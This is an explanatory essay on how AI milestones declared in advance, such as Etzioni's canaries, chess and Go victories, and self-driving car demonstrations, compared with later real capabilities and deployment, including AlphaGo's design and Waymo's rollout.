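# How well AI milestones declared in advance predicted real capabilities and their use

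## What a declared signpost is and how to tell whether it worked

A signpost is an achievement that someone publicly names in advance as evidence that some larger artificial intelligence (AI) capability or effect is near. People who build or study AI have named such achievements for about seventy years, including a program that beats a champion at a board game, a car that drives itself, and a machine that can hold a conversation. Signposts appeal to anyone who has to plan, because the larger capability or effect is hard to predict and may be hard to undo.

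In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a short list of signposts in the MIT Technology Review article "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He was tired of an argument that neither side could win. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others warned that a machine more capable than people might escape human control. Etzioni thought this fear was overblown and distracted from unemployment, privacy and fairness. So he asked what people would see first if the danger were close. He called his answers canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air.

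The canary that most interested Etzioni was the automatic formulation of learning problems. He said that in machine learning, people choose the question, label the data and write the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong the program's answers are. The computer only finds regularities in the data. In an October 2020 interview, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, he compared this to penguin chicks swallowing food their parents have caught and chewed. A program that did the whole job would be a canary. Self-driving cars would be another, but only if they drove as well as people; a limited service with a good safety record would not count. A third would be an AI doctor that could interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, which is far more than reading scans. The fourth would be passing a limited version of the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal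 to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. Etzioni would count a substantive conversation on a rich topic. When he told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that a trophy would not fit in his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, it had no answer.

Etzioni also explained why he had left out Go and the full Turing test. He did not count Go as a canary, although the program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, because engineers at the AI company DeepMind had framed the problem and designed the solution. He called the win a human victory. He excluded the Turing test, the best-known signpost in the field, because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence, so the test would give no warning. His interviewer, the philosopher John Etchemendy, disagreed, saying that programs had done well on the test by dodging questions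 and changing the subject. Etzioni answered that his own version would begin with the entire SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essays, and the two men came close to agreement only by substituting this different test.

If a canary did collapse, Etzioni wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and settle on red lines before human-level AI emerged. He picked tasks too hard for a narrow trick to accomplish, but a machine that can do everything a doctor does is already most of the way to human level, and a signpost that close to the danger leaves less time to prepare. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, partly supports him by arguing that anyone who puts driverless cars and AI doctors into practical use will already have had to solve smaller versions of the safety problem. Englander added that whether those solutions would carry over to a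 more general AI is a separate debate.

### Date, meaning and lead time

Someone who declares a signpost can make three claims about it. A date claim is about when the signpost will be hit, meaning when its stated condition will be met. A meaning claim is about what else will be true at that point. A lead-time claim is about how long after that the larger development it was meant to signal will arrive.

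People often make one of these claims without the others. Etzioni's canaries had a meaning and a rough lead time but no date. In Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*, he instead gave a date, predicting that by 2035 driving inside Seattle would be a hobby, like hunting, and no longer a way to commute. He invited people to make fun of him if he was wrong. The prediction can be checked because it names a city and a year, but it doesn't commit him to any claim about AI in general. The claims can also fail separately. A forecaster may correctly predict the year in which a program passes a professional exam but be wrong that the program can then do the job.

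Predicted dates are the easiest claims to check but probably the least useful. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) complained that expert surveys produce years and probabilities without showing why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. They proposed that experts instead list the milestones on the way to some event, then draw an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first allows progress on the second. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a canary, and so is a bottleneck that blocks the way to an important later step. They tried the method on interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning short of human-level performance. One of the three canaries they identified was flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge, which they thought would make continual learning possible. Cremer and Whittlestone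 drew the arrows themselves and called the map far from definitive.

Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries rest on different reasoning from Etzioni's. For them, a milestone matters because it helps to bring about the larger development. Etzioni's AI doctor would be evidence of human-level AI rather than a cause of it, if he is right that only broad ability could do the whole of a doctor's work. That inference fails if somebody finds a narrower way to do the work, which was his objection to Go as a canary.

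Researchers are still declaring signposts, and many recent ones concern AI that helps build AI. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers described milestones they expected or evidence that would change their view considerably. Coding came up most often. One participant would be impressed if AI wrote 10,000 lines of code without an error, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Several pointed to the length of the tasks that AI can finish alone, which the nonprofit METR measures. Another suggested watching for a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, and two mentioned companies deciding to keep their models in-house for a research advantage.

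*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments adopt concrete triggers of this sort. Under these triggers, planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The software trigger looks much easier to apply, because two honest people could count the share of research that AI has automated and get very different numbers.

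Resolution criteria are the rules, written beforehand, that decide whether a forecast or signpost has come true. Etzioni gave none for his canaries. He did not say how long a conversation must last or who judges whether it was substantive, so a believer can claim that the signpost has been reached while a sceptic denies it.

### From demonstration to economic effect

Even with good rules, saying that AI "can" do something may describe very different situations. In an August 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people make outrageously wrong predictions because they jump between time scales. His four scales are research, hype, deployment at scale and the reshaping of the economy. Three of them correspond to the stages that an AI capability passes through.

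| Stage | What has happened | Time that Brooks allows |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A system does the task at least once, under conditions its builders chose | 10 to 20 years from the research idea, sometimes much longer |
| Benchmark | Researchers compare systems with each other or with people on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule | No figure |
| Deployment | Real users rely on the system for the task outside a test | No figure |
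| Broad use | The system does a substantial share of the task across a market or profession | Typically 20 years or more from a solid product for software, longer for hardware |
| Effect on the economy | The technology reshapes how the economy works | More than 50 years of continuous use at scale |

Hype is not in the table because it can occur at any stage, and it grows much faster than the rest. In mid-2025, Brooks saw no advertisements on San Francisco's buses for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves). A year later, nearly all the AI advertisements he saw on buses were for agents. Research also has a fast phase. Once an idea works in the laboratory, variations on it appear about every six months, which may mislead observers into expecting the later stages to go as quickly.

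Brooks's main example of slow research is the neural network, the technique behind today's AI. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, and by 1960 researchers had settled on the kind still in use. Networks overtook older methods of labelling images only in 2012, and large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, took roughly another decade. His example of slow deployment is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began in 1969. Linux, a free version, followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012. Hardware takes even longer. Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and in 2026 he still considered the number of driverless taxis tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco. An earlier essay, *Deployment at scale takes decades*, describes one of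 his own research contributions, now central to drones and agricultural robots, which took thirty years to start becoming practical.

These are one experienced engineer's rules of thumb, and he picked the examples knowing how they came out. The durations also depend on where the count starts. Linux took 21 years to win over Microsoft counting from 1991, and 43 counting from Unix. Brooks says software adoption is slow partly because companies wait to see how a product works for others before they rebuild their business around it, which may matter less for a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser. When a reader asked whether cycles of 20 to 50 years might now have shrunk to 10, Brooks replied that people in every one of his examples had thought their own time was different. That may be true, but what enthusiasts believed doesn't measure how fast technology is adopted. His durations are a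 hypothesis that individual cases can test.

AI researchers as a group have also expected a long wait between capability and use. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability. Question wording may account for some of the 69-year gap, since Sarma and colleagues report that wording alone can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years. Leading benchmarks, by contrast, often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too near the top for the test to tell them apart. AI systems can therefore reach a benchmark score declared as a signpost long before anyone's work changes.

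### False alarms and missed warnings

A flood warning can turn out in four ways, as Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* sets them out. A flood follows the warning, or the warning proves empty, or a flood comes that nobody warned of, or nobody warns and the river stays put. Forecasters condense the record into two ratios:

- Probability of detection = floods with a warning ÷ all floods
- False alarm ratio = warnings without a flood ÷ all warnings

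Signposts can go wrong in the same two ways. A false alarm occurs when a signpost is hit but the expected capability or effect does not follow in the expected time. An old example is the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Etzioni recalled in the Stanford HAI interview that people concluded human-level intelligence must be close if a machine could do the work of trained logicians. Half a century later, it had not arrived. Etchemendy, who works on theorem proving, added that the problems had very quickly become much harder.

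A missed warning is the reverse case, in which the capability or effect arrives before the signpost is hit, or without it. Suppose someone in 2020 had taken human-level driving as the sign that AI would soon enter skilled intellectual work. (Etzioni did not; he treated driverless cars as a sign of human-level AI.) That person would have missed the change. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's CSET, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies. Driverless cars were still rare on most streets at the time.

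Flood agencies can calculate their ratios because they issue many warnings of the same kind. AI signposts are few and unlike one another, and people remember the famous ones partly because something dramatic happened. Most people who declare a signpost also give no lead time, so nobody can tell a false alarm from a correct warning about something that is slow to arrive. Fifty years was long enough to tell which the Logic Theorist was, but five might not have been.

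Whether a false alarm or a miss is worse depends on the consequences of each. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022), the agency's instruction on scoring its own forecasts, allows for deliberately predicting a rare event too often when missing it would be expensive, as with fog at airports. Cremer and Whittlestone similarly would rather spend a little too much on watching AI canaries that turn out to mean nothing than miss a large change. They concede that a bad list of canaries can waste money and draw attention away from more important things. They also concede that a warning depends on some delay between milestones, and that in some cases progress after a canary could be very rapid.

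A forecast can also be accurate without being useful. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate, but it improves nobody's decision. The National Weather Service also warns about forecasts that score well by always predicting the usual outcome. If winds at some location are light 80 percent of the time, a forecaster who predicts light winds every day will be right 80 percent of the time but will never warn of a storm. Similarly, an AI expert who answers "not this year" to every question about a breakthrough will have an excellent record but will miss the year when the breakthrough happens.

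Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks it is a mistake to wait for a sign at all. He argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that history shows major technologies often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to scientists in the field. A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away since before the reader was born.

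The essay's title refers to a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which a room slowly filled with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Students on their own reacted 75 percent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm works mainly by giving people public permission to leave without looking foolish, since smoke under a door is better evidence of fire. He criticizes people who wait for some unspecified future event, and Etzioni partly answers that criticism by naming the event in advance. But a signpost will work as an alarm only if people have also agreed to act when it is reached, and Etzioni's list came with no such agreement.

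The same questions apply to every signpost, whether it is a game of Go or a medical scan. Who declared it, and in what exact words? The original wording matters because people tend to remember a harder or easier condition once they know the result. The source matters because a founder raising money and a sceptic tired of hype have opposite reasons for making the condition easy or hard. When was the condition met, and was that the first demonstration or a benchmark result years later? What followed, how long did each step take, and at which stage, if any, did progress stop?

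## Chess and Go

Chess was the first famous milestone for AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He was also speaking for Allen Newell, with whom he had built the Logic Theorist. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage, which contains three more ten-year predictions, about mathematical theorems, music and psychology. Simon also predicted that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

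Chess took forty years, thirty more than Simon had predicted. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in a 1997 match, though the title was not at stake. The following year, the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon where he had published the prediction. In their exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

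Deep Blue's critics complained that IBM had tailored its methods to one narrow problem, and they proposed the board game Go as a better test. *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, July 1997) quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, who thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". The article's writer, rather than Hut, said that a win over a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing.

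Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, disagreed about both. He argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that engineers could build a champion-level Go machine within ten years, using brute force, which means examining enormous numbers of positions with little judgement about each. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions per second, about 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough. He wrote that success would further vindicate brute force as a general approach to computing, and noted that researchers were already applying it to protein folding. The leading Go programmers of the day belittled the idea.

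### Why Go resisted search

In principle, a computer can play games like chess and Go perfectly by listing every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then working backward from the wins. The number of sequences is roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a position and d is the length of the game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, which gives around 10^123 sequences. For Go, it puts b at about 250 and d at about 150, which gives nearly 10^360. Both are too many for any computer to examine.

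Chess programs get round this by stopping early and scoring the position reached. Deep Blue typically looked 12 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. To score a position, it added up the values of the pieces, with extra points for features that grandmasters had helped to choose. Hsu thought this formula judged a single position about as well as a middling amateur would. Deep Blue's search depth made up for this weakness. In brute-force chess programs, looking one move further ahead added 200 to 300 rating points, enough to win four games out of five against the shallower version.

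Both parts of this method were harder in Go. A player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, and The New York Times calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead. Hsu thought this was manageable, because programs can discard most branches of the search tree without following them to the end.

Scoring a Go position was even harder. A chess queen is worth about nine pawns wherever it stands, but all Go stones are identical, and a stone counts only if the opponent cannot eventually capture it. Hsu estimated that working out whether one group of stones would survive could require searching between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions. A typical game may have more than ten such groups at once, each affecting its neighbours. He hoped to store the results and reuse them.

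From about 2005, other researchers avoided scoring altogether by using Monte Carlo tree search. The program tries a move, plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeats this many times. In an example from Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), move A leads to a win in 73 percent of the random games and move B in 54 percent, so A looks better. The program then spends more time on the promising branches. Programs improved rapidly at first and then more slowly, and by 2014 the best played as well as a very strong amateur.

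### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo, the program DeepMind announced in January 2016, kept the tree search and added neural networks that had learned to judge moves and positions. DeepMind built it in four steps:

1. It trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move a strong human player would make. The network was right 57 percent of the time. The best earlier system managed 44 percent.
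2. A copy of that network played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it towards whatever won. The new version beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.
3. The improved player then generated some 30 million games. DeepMind took one position from each to train a "value network", which estimates who will win from a given position. An earlier attempt that used every position from human games had failed, because the network memorised the results.
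4. During a match, the tree search used the policy network to decide which moves to look at and the value network to judge where they led.

In the fourth step, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest value of Q + u at each point in the tree. Q is the move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves an expert would consider and shifts towards those with the best results. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. This combination worked better than either part alone. After the search, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

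AlphaGo chose candidate moves with a network trained to imitate human play. This network worked better in the search than a stronger one trained by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a wider variety of good moves.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul, and in May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, 3–0. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), the post announcing the win over Fan Hui, reported that experts had expected such a result to take at least another ten years. Hut had estimated a hundred years, but it took nineteen. Hsu's ten-year deadline fell in October 2017, so he was right even if only the match against Ke Jie counts.

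Hsu was right about the date but wrong about the method, an error that grading forecasts by date alone would miss. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, although its larger version still needed 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. The method determines what a win is evidence for. If a machine searching a trillion positions per second had beaten Lee, the natural conclusion would have been that speed can replace judgement, and that the next problems to be solved would be those that need only a crude scoring formula and faster chips. AlphaGo was evidence that a machine can learn judgement from examples and practice, which points to a different set of problems.

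### What followed from the Go match

Hardly anyone needed a machine to play Go, and the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, judged that AlphaGo's victory had little concrete impact outside the worlds of Go and computer science. Any larger effect had to come through other systems. In a March 2026 retrospective, *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), wrote that the win showed the techniques were ready for real scientific problems, and that DeepMind had since applied AlphaGo's approach to many of them. He has an obvious interest in showing that the match led directly to a Nobel prize, so each step in his account needs checking.

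The link to AlphaZero is the best supported. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that was given only the rules, with no human games. It started with random moves and learned by playing itself, with almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). After four hours of training on 5,000 specialised chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while searching 80 thousand positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million. The chess result is more impressive because the rules of chess vary across the board and by direction, whereas Go's are uniform, which had suited AlphaGo's networks unusually well.

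AlphaFold's link to Go matters most, but it is much weaker. In Seoul in March 2016, Hassabis told David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, that DeepMind could now definitely solve protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Hassabis recalled in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that the project began roughly the day after the team came home. According to Kahn, the team's first idea was to use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, as it had for Go. That proved problematic, partly because protein folding has no opponent, so the program could not learn by playing against itself.

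The team turned to supervised learning, in which a network learns to match known inputs to known answers. The answers were roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment and put in a public database. The first AlphaFold won the field's main competition in 2018, but within months DeepMind concluded that it would never be accurate enough for biologists to use, and started again with new designs. AlphaFold 2, which succeeded in November 2020, does not play against itself or search a tree of moves, but compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives and directly outputs the positions of the protein's atoms.

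AlphaGo mostly gave the AlphaFold project confidence and experience of long projects that get worse before they get better. For its first six months to a year, AlphaFold 2 was less accurate than its predecessor, and Hassabis credits DeepMind's work on games with getting the team through that period. Even the confidence may not have been decisive, since Hassabis had been thinking about protein folding since the 1990s. AlphaFold's results went far beyond anything Go produced. DeepMind has published predicted structures for some 200 million proteins, and Hassabis reports that more than 3 million researchers use them.

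Hassabis claims a deeper similarity between Go and protein folding. He points out in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that Go has about 10^170 possible positions and an average protein about 10^300 possible shapes, and that in both cases a network learned which small fraction was plausible. That description is fair, but it also fits a great deal of other machine learning, including work that came before AlphaGo.

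People also often cite data-centre cooling as an early benefit of AlphaGo, because of the timing. Four months after the Lee match, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced that machine learning had cut the energy Google used to cool a data centre. DeepMind trained some networks on past sensor readings to predict how efficiently the building would run, and others to predict temperature and pressure an hour ahead so that the system would not recommend anything unsafe (ACHR News, *Machine learning reduces Google data center cooling bill by 40%*). Hassabis reportedly compared the system to DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, according to a report relayed in TWIML's *Google Uses Machine Learning to Cut Datacenter Power Usage*. The cooling system is better described as related to AlphaGo than as derived from it, and the 2026 retrospective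 leaves it out.

| System | What it learned from | Played against itself | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, then its own | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Its own games | Yes | Yes |
| Data-centre cooling (2016) | Sensor records | None reported | None reported |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Known protein structures and its own most confident predictions | No | No |

Among the other systems in the retrospective, AlphaProof is the most clearly related to AlphaGo. It applies AlphaZero's learning and search to formal mathematics. AlphaEvolve, which looks for better computer code, is less closely related. Hassabis compares searching through programs to searching through Go moves, but does not say which of AlphaGo's techniques AlphaEvolve uses.

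### What the victories signalled

Etzioni did not count AlphaGo as a canary because people had framed the problem, and others also doubted how much its win showed. In a 2016 follow-up to the 1997 New York Times article, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, Hut admitted that he had been "way off", and the same journalist withdrew the earlier claim about what a win would mean. The follow-up also noted that fifteen of AlphaGo's makers had gone on stage in Seoul, and argued that Lee had really been playing against a large team. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that AlphaGo could not generalise even to similar games with different rules. It also needed millions of examples where a person needs a few, and the Go question in a 2016 survey of AI researchers accounted for this difference.

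On this view, success at Go in 2016 should not have helped with other problems over the next decade. The trained program would only play Go, and each new success would need its own experts to choose a problem and design a system for it. This was about right for Deep Blue. Twenty years after the Kasparov match, the best chess programs still had a very similar design, and adapting them to anything else took a lot of human work. Anyone who took the chess win as a sign that machines were close to the full range of human thought was wrong.

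The prediction was half right for AlphaGo. AlphaFold did need its own experts, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that even an AlphaZero network trained on chess cannot play Go well. But the training method carried over to two other games within 21 months. As recently as 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues had written that a program able to learn any game from its rules would be a big step towards general-purpose AI, and that machine learning had made no real progress on it. People still had to frame the problem for AlphaZero, but they had far less framing to do. Etzioni's objection does not account for this progress because it treats framing as either present or absent.

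The rival reading is that the win showed the power of a method. Silver and colleagues hoped in 2016 that it would bring human-level performance in other problems that looked intractable. In 2026, when he already knew where the methods had worked, Hassabis listed the conditions a problem must meet: a huge number of combinations, plenty of data or a simulator to practise in, and a clear score. Board games and formal proofs fit these conditions very well. The conditions also explain why progress was slower in real buildings, where a program cannot practise millions of times and mistakes are expensive. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent at two commercial sites, six years after the Google result, and listed evaluation and safety limits among the difficulties.

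This reading did less well on the two largest developments of the decade. Hassabis's forecast about proteins came true in under five years, but by a different method from the one his team first tried. Hsu had also been wrong about the method for Go, and he had named protein folding as a job for brute force. Large language models were a bigger miss, because they grew out of predicting text and nothing about a Go match in 2016 would have led an observer to watch for them. Hassabis does say that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's model, use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

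A broader claim about the method is easier to defend, namely that neural networks with enough data can learn judgement that nobody knows how to write down. That claim covers proteins and language as well as Go. But researchers already had good evidence for it from image recognition in 2012, and Silver and colleagues cited that work as their reason for trying such networks on Go. Describing the method more broadly therefore makes its record look better, but the Go match could have revealed less of that record.

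## Self-driving cars

Lack of demand cannot explain why self-driving cars have taken so long to come into use, because a working one, unlike a Go program, would have had customers immediately. Engineers demonstrated a self-driving car on a motorway in the 1980s, but the American public could not hail a driverless taxi until 2020. As of late 2026, Waymo, the country's largest driverless taxi service, accounts for less than 0.01% of American driving.

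### From an empty motorway to a taxi service

In 1987 a van that the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had fitted with cameras and computers drove itself at up to 96 kilometres per hour along a motorway with no other traffic. Its program tracked the edges of the lane, predicted where they would appear next, and corrected its predictions when they were wrong. In 1995 a Mercedes saloon from the same group travelled about 1,700 kilometres between Munich and Denmark in ordinary traffic and did about 95 percent of the driving itself. A person still had to drive the other 85 kilometres, and a taxi travelling empty would have no one to do this.

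DARPA, the American military's research agency, removed the person. It held three races for vehicles with nobody aboard and no remote control.

| Race | Course | Rules | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | Ten hours; $1 million prize | 0 of 15 |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert in Nevada | Ten hours; $2 million prize | 5 of 23, four of them in time |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a disused air base in California | Six hours; obey traffic law among other robots and human drivers; $2 million prize | 6 of 11 |

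The best vehicle in DARPA's 2004 desert race got stuck after a little over seven miles. Nineteen months later, all but one of the finalists beat that distance, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. The desert races mostly tested whether a vehicle could stay on a track, since DARPA gave each team a list of route coordinates two hours before the start. The 2007 race added merging, parking and taking turns at junctions, but left out pedestrians and traffic lights. Carnegie Mellon University's car won at an average of about 14 miles per hour, and two other finalists bumped into each other.

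Google began its self-driving car project in January 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. The project became Waymo, which now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, according to Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*. Its service reached 14 cities when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

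| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns's van drives on an empty motorway | 1987 | |
| First DARPA race | March 2004 | About 17 years |
| Second DARPA race | October 2005 | 1 year 7 months |
| DARPA's city race | November 2007 | 2 years 1 month |
| Google starts its project | January 2009 | 1 year 2 months |
| Public can pay for a ride with no driver, in Phoenix | October 2020 | 11 years 9 months |
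| Waymo serves 14 US cities | September 2026 | 5 years 11 months |

Deployment came 33 years after Dickmanns's demonstration and 13 years after the city race. The city race is the fairer starting point for judging the forecasters of the 2010s, who had seen robots go from total failure in a desert to driving on city streets in under four years. A forecaster who expected the next stage to take equally long would have predicted that robot taxis would arrive in about 2011.

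### What people declared

In 2004, the year no vehicle finished DARPA's first Grand Challenge for driverless cars, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which jobs computers would take. They reasoned that a computer can do a task once somebody can write down the rules for it. They gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be difficult to automate. The driver has to judge speeds, watch for pedestrians and guess what other people will do, and Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone writing rules for all of that.

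By 2010 Google's cars were turning left on Californian streets, with a person ready to take over. Levy and Murnane's 2004 book has since become a stock example of underestimating computers. Its reasoning failed for much the same reason as the doubts about Go, because programs could learn much of the judgement from data. But the book was about jobs, and twenty-two years later people still do nearly all the paid driving in the United States. It would have been a good guide for a young truck driver in 2004.

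In April 2019, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He was counting cars that customers already owned or would soon buy, which a software update was supposed to turn into taxis. The forecast was easy to check because it gave a number and a date, and Tesla had no robotaxis by the end of 2020. Musk had a reason to sound confident, since Tesla raised more than $2 billion from investors the next month.

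Tesla started a service in Austin in 2025. According to Brooks (2026) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, it began with 30 cars, each with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla had reported at least seven accidents by October. That month Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and in November he said the fleet would double, which would make 60. Sacra dates Tesla's first unsupervised rides to 2026, but in a mid-2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) still described people sitting in the cars or following right behind them.

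Other executives were also too optimistic. Brooks keeps a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen had come due by the start of 2026, and by Brooks's count none had come true. He chose the list and marks it strictly, but the record would still be poor under much more lenient marking.

Brooks published his own forecasts on January 1, 2018. Most of them give a year before which something will not happen.

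| What Brooks said would not happen before the date | Date | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 |
| Such taxis in ten major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo reached ten cities in February 2026, with cars that only work as taxis |
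| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within some area of a major city | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service looked much like this by the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York | 2035 | Not yet |

Brooks's ten-city forecast is the most impressive. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* puts Waymo's tenth market in February 2026, fourteen months after Brooks's earliest date. A forecast that something won't happen before 2025 would be correct even if it never happened, so the small margin makes this one informative. Many readers in 2018 had thought Brooks very pessimistic.

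The other rows depend on what counts as driverless. On a plain reading, Brooks missed the 2032 forecast by eight years, and the 2021 forecast by three months if suburbs count as a major city. He disputes both misses, arguing that in 2018 everyone understood a self-driving car to need no human help, whereas Waymo's cars get help from remote staff. That is a fair account of the original promise, but his forecasts included no rule about remote staff, and he now applies one where it helps his record.

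Brooks has relaxed the rule for his 2028 forecast to count services with remote operators, though not ones with a safety driver in a front seat. He still expects fewer than fifty cities. He argued that Waymo would double to ten cities in 2026 and would then have to grow fivefold in a single year. Waymo has grown faster than that. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported 15 cities in October, with 15 more listed as next. Waymo would still have to add 35 cities in 2027 to reach fifty, after adding about ten in 2026, so Brooks will probably be right.

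A count of cities also gives equal weight to services of very different sizes. According to figures cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), San Francisco had more than 1,200 Waymo cars in September and Los Angeles more than 900, while Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio had a few dozen each.

### What the demonstrations left out

Dickmanns and DARPA could choose where and when to run their cars, while a taxi company has to handle whatever happens in the city, and a large fleet encounters unusual situations every day. Brooks watched an empty Waymo try to squeeze past a delivery truck on his steep San Francisco street while the truck's driver was unloading a pallet that stuck out past its side. The delivery driver had to walk toward the car three times to make it back away. Brooks thinks a human driver would have understood the situation and turned around.

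On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead light as a stop sign, as California drivers do, but the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm this first. They passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. Waymo had added the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was small. The step had worked in smaller outages, so a test with a few cars would not have exposed the problem.

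Some of Waymo's human helpers talk to passengers. Others look through a car's cameras and give it instructions, such as to ignore a dead signal or turn left instead of right, but do not steer it. Gig workers find cars through an app and fix problems the cars cannot, earning about $20 to close a door that a passenger left open. They can earn as much as $80 for towing a stuck car, according to Fortune (2026).

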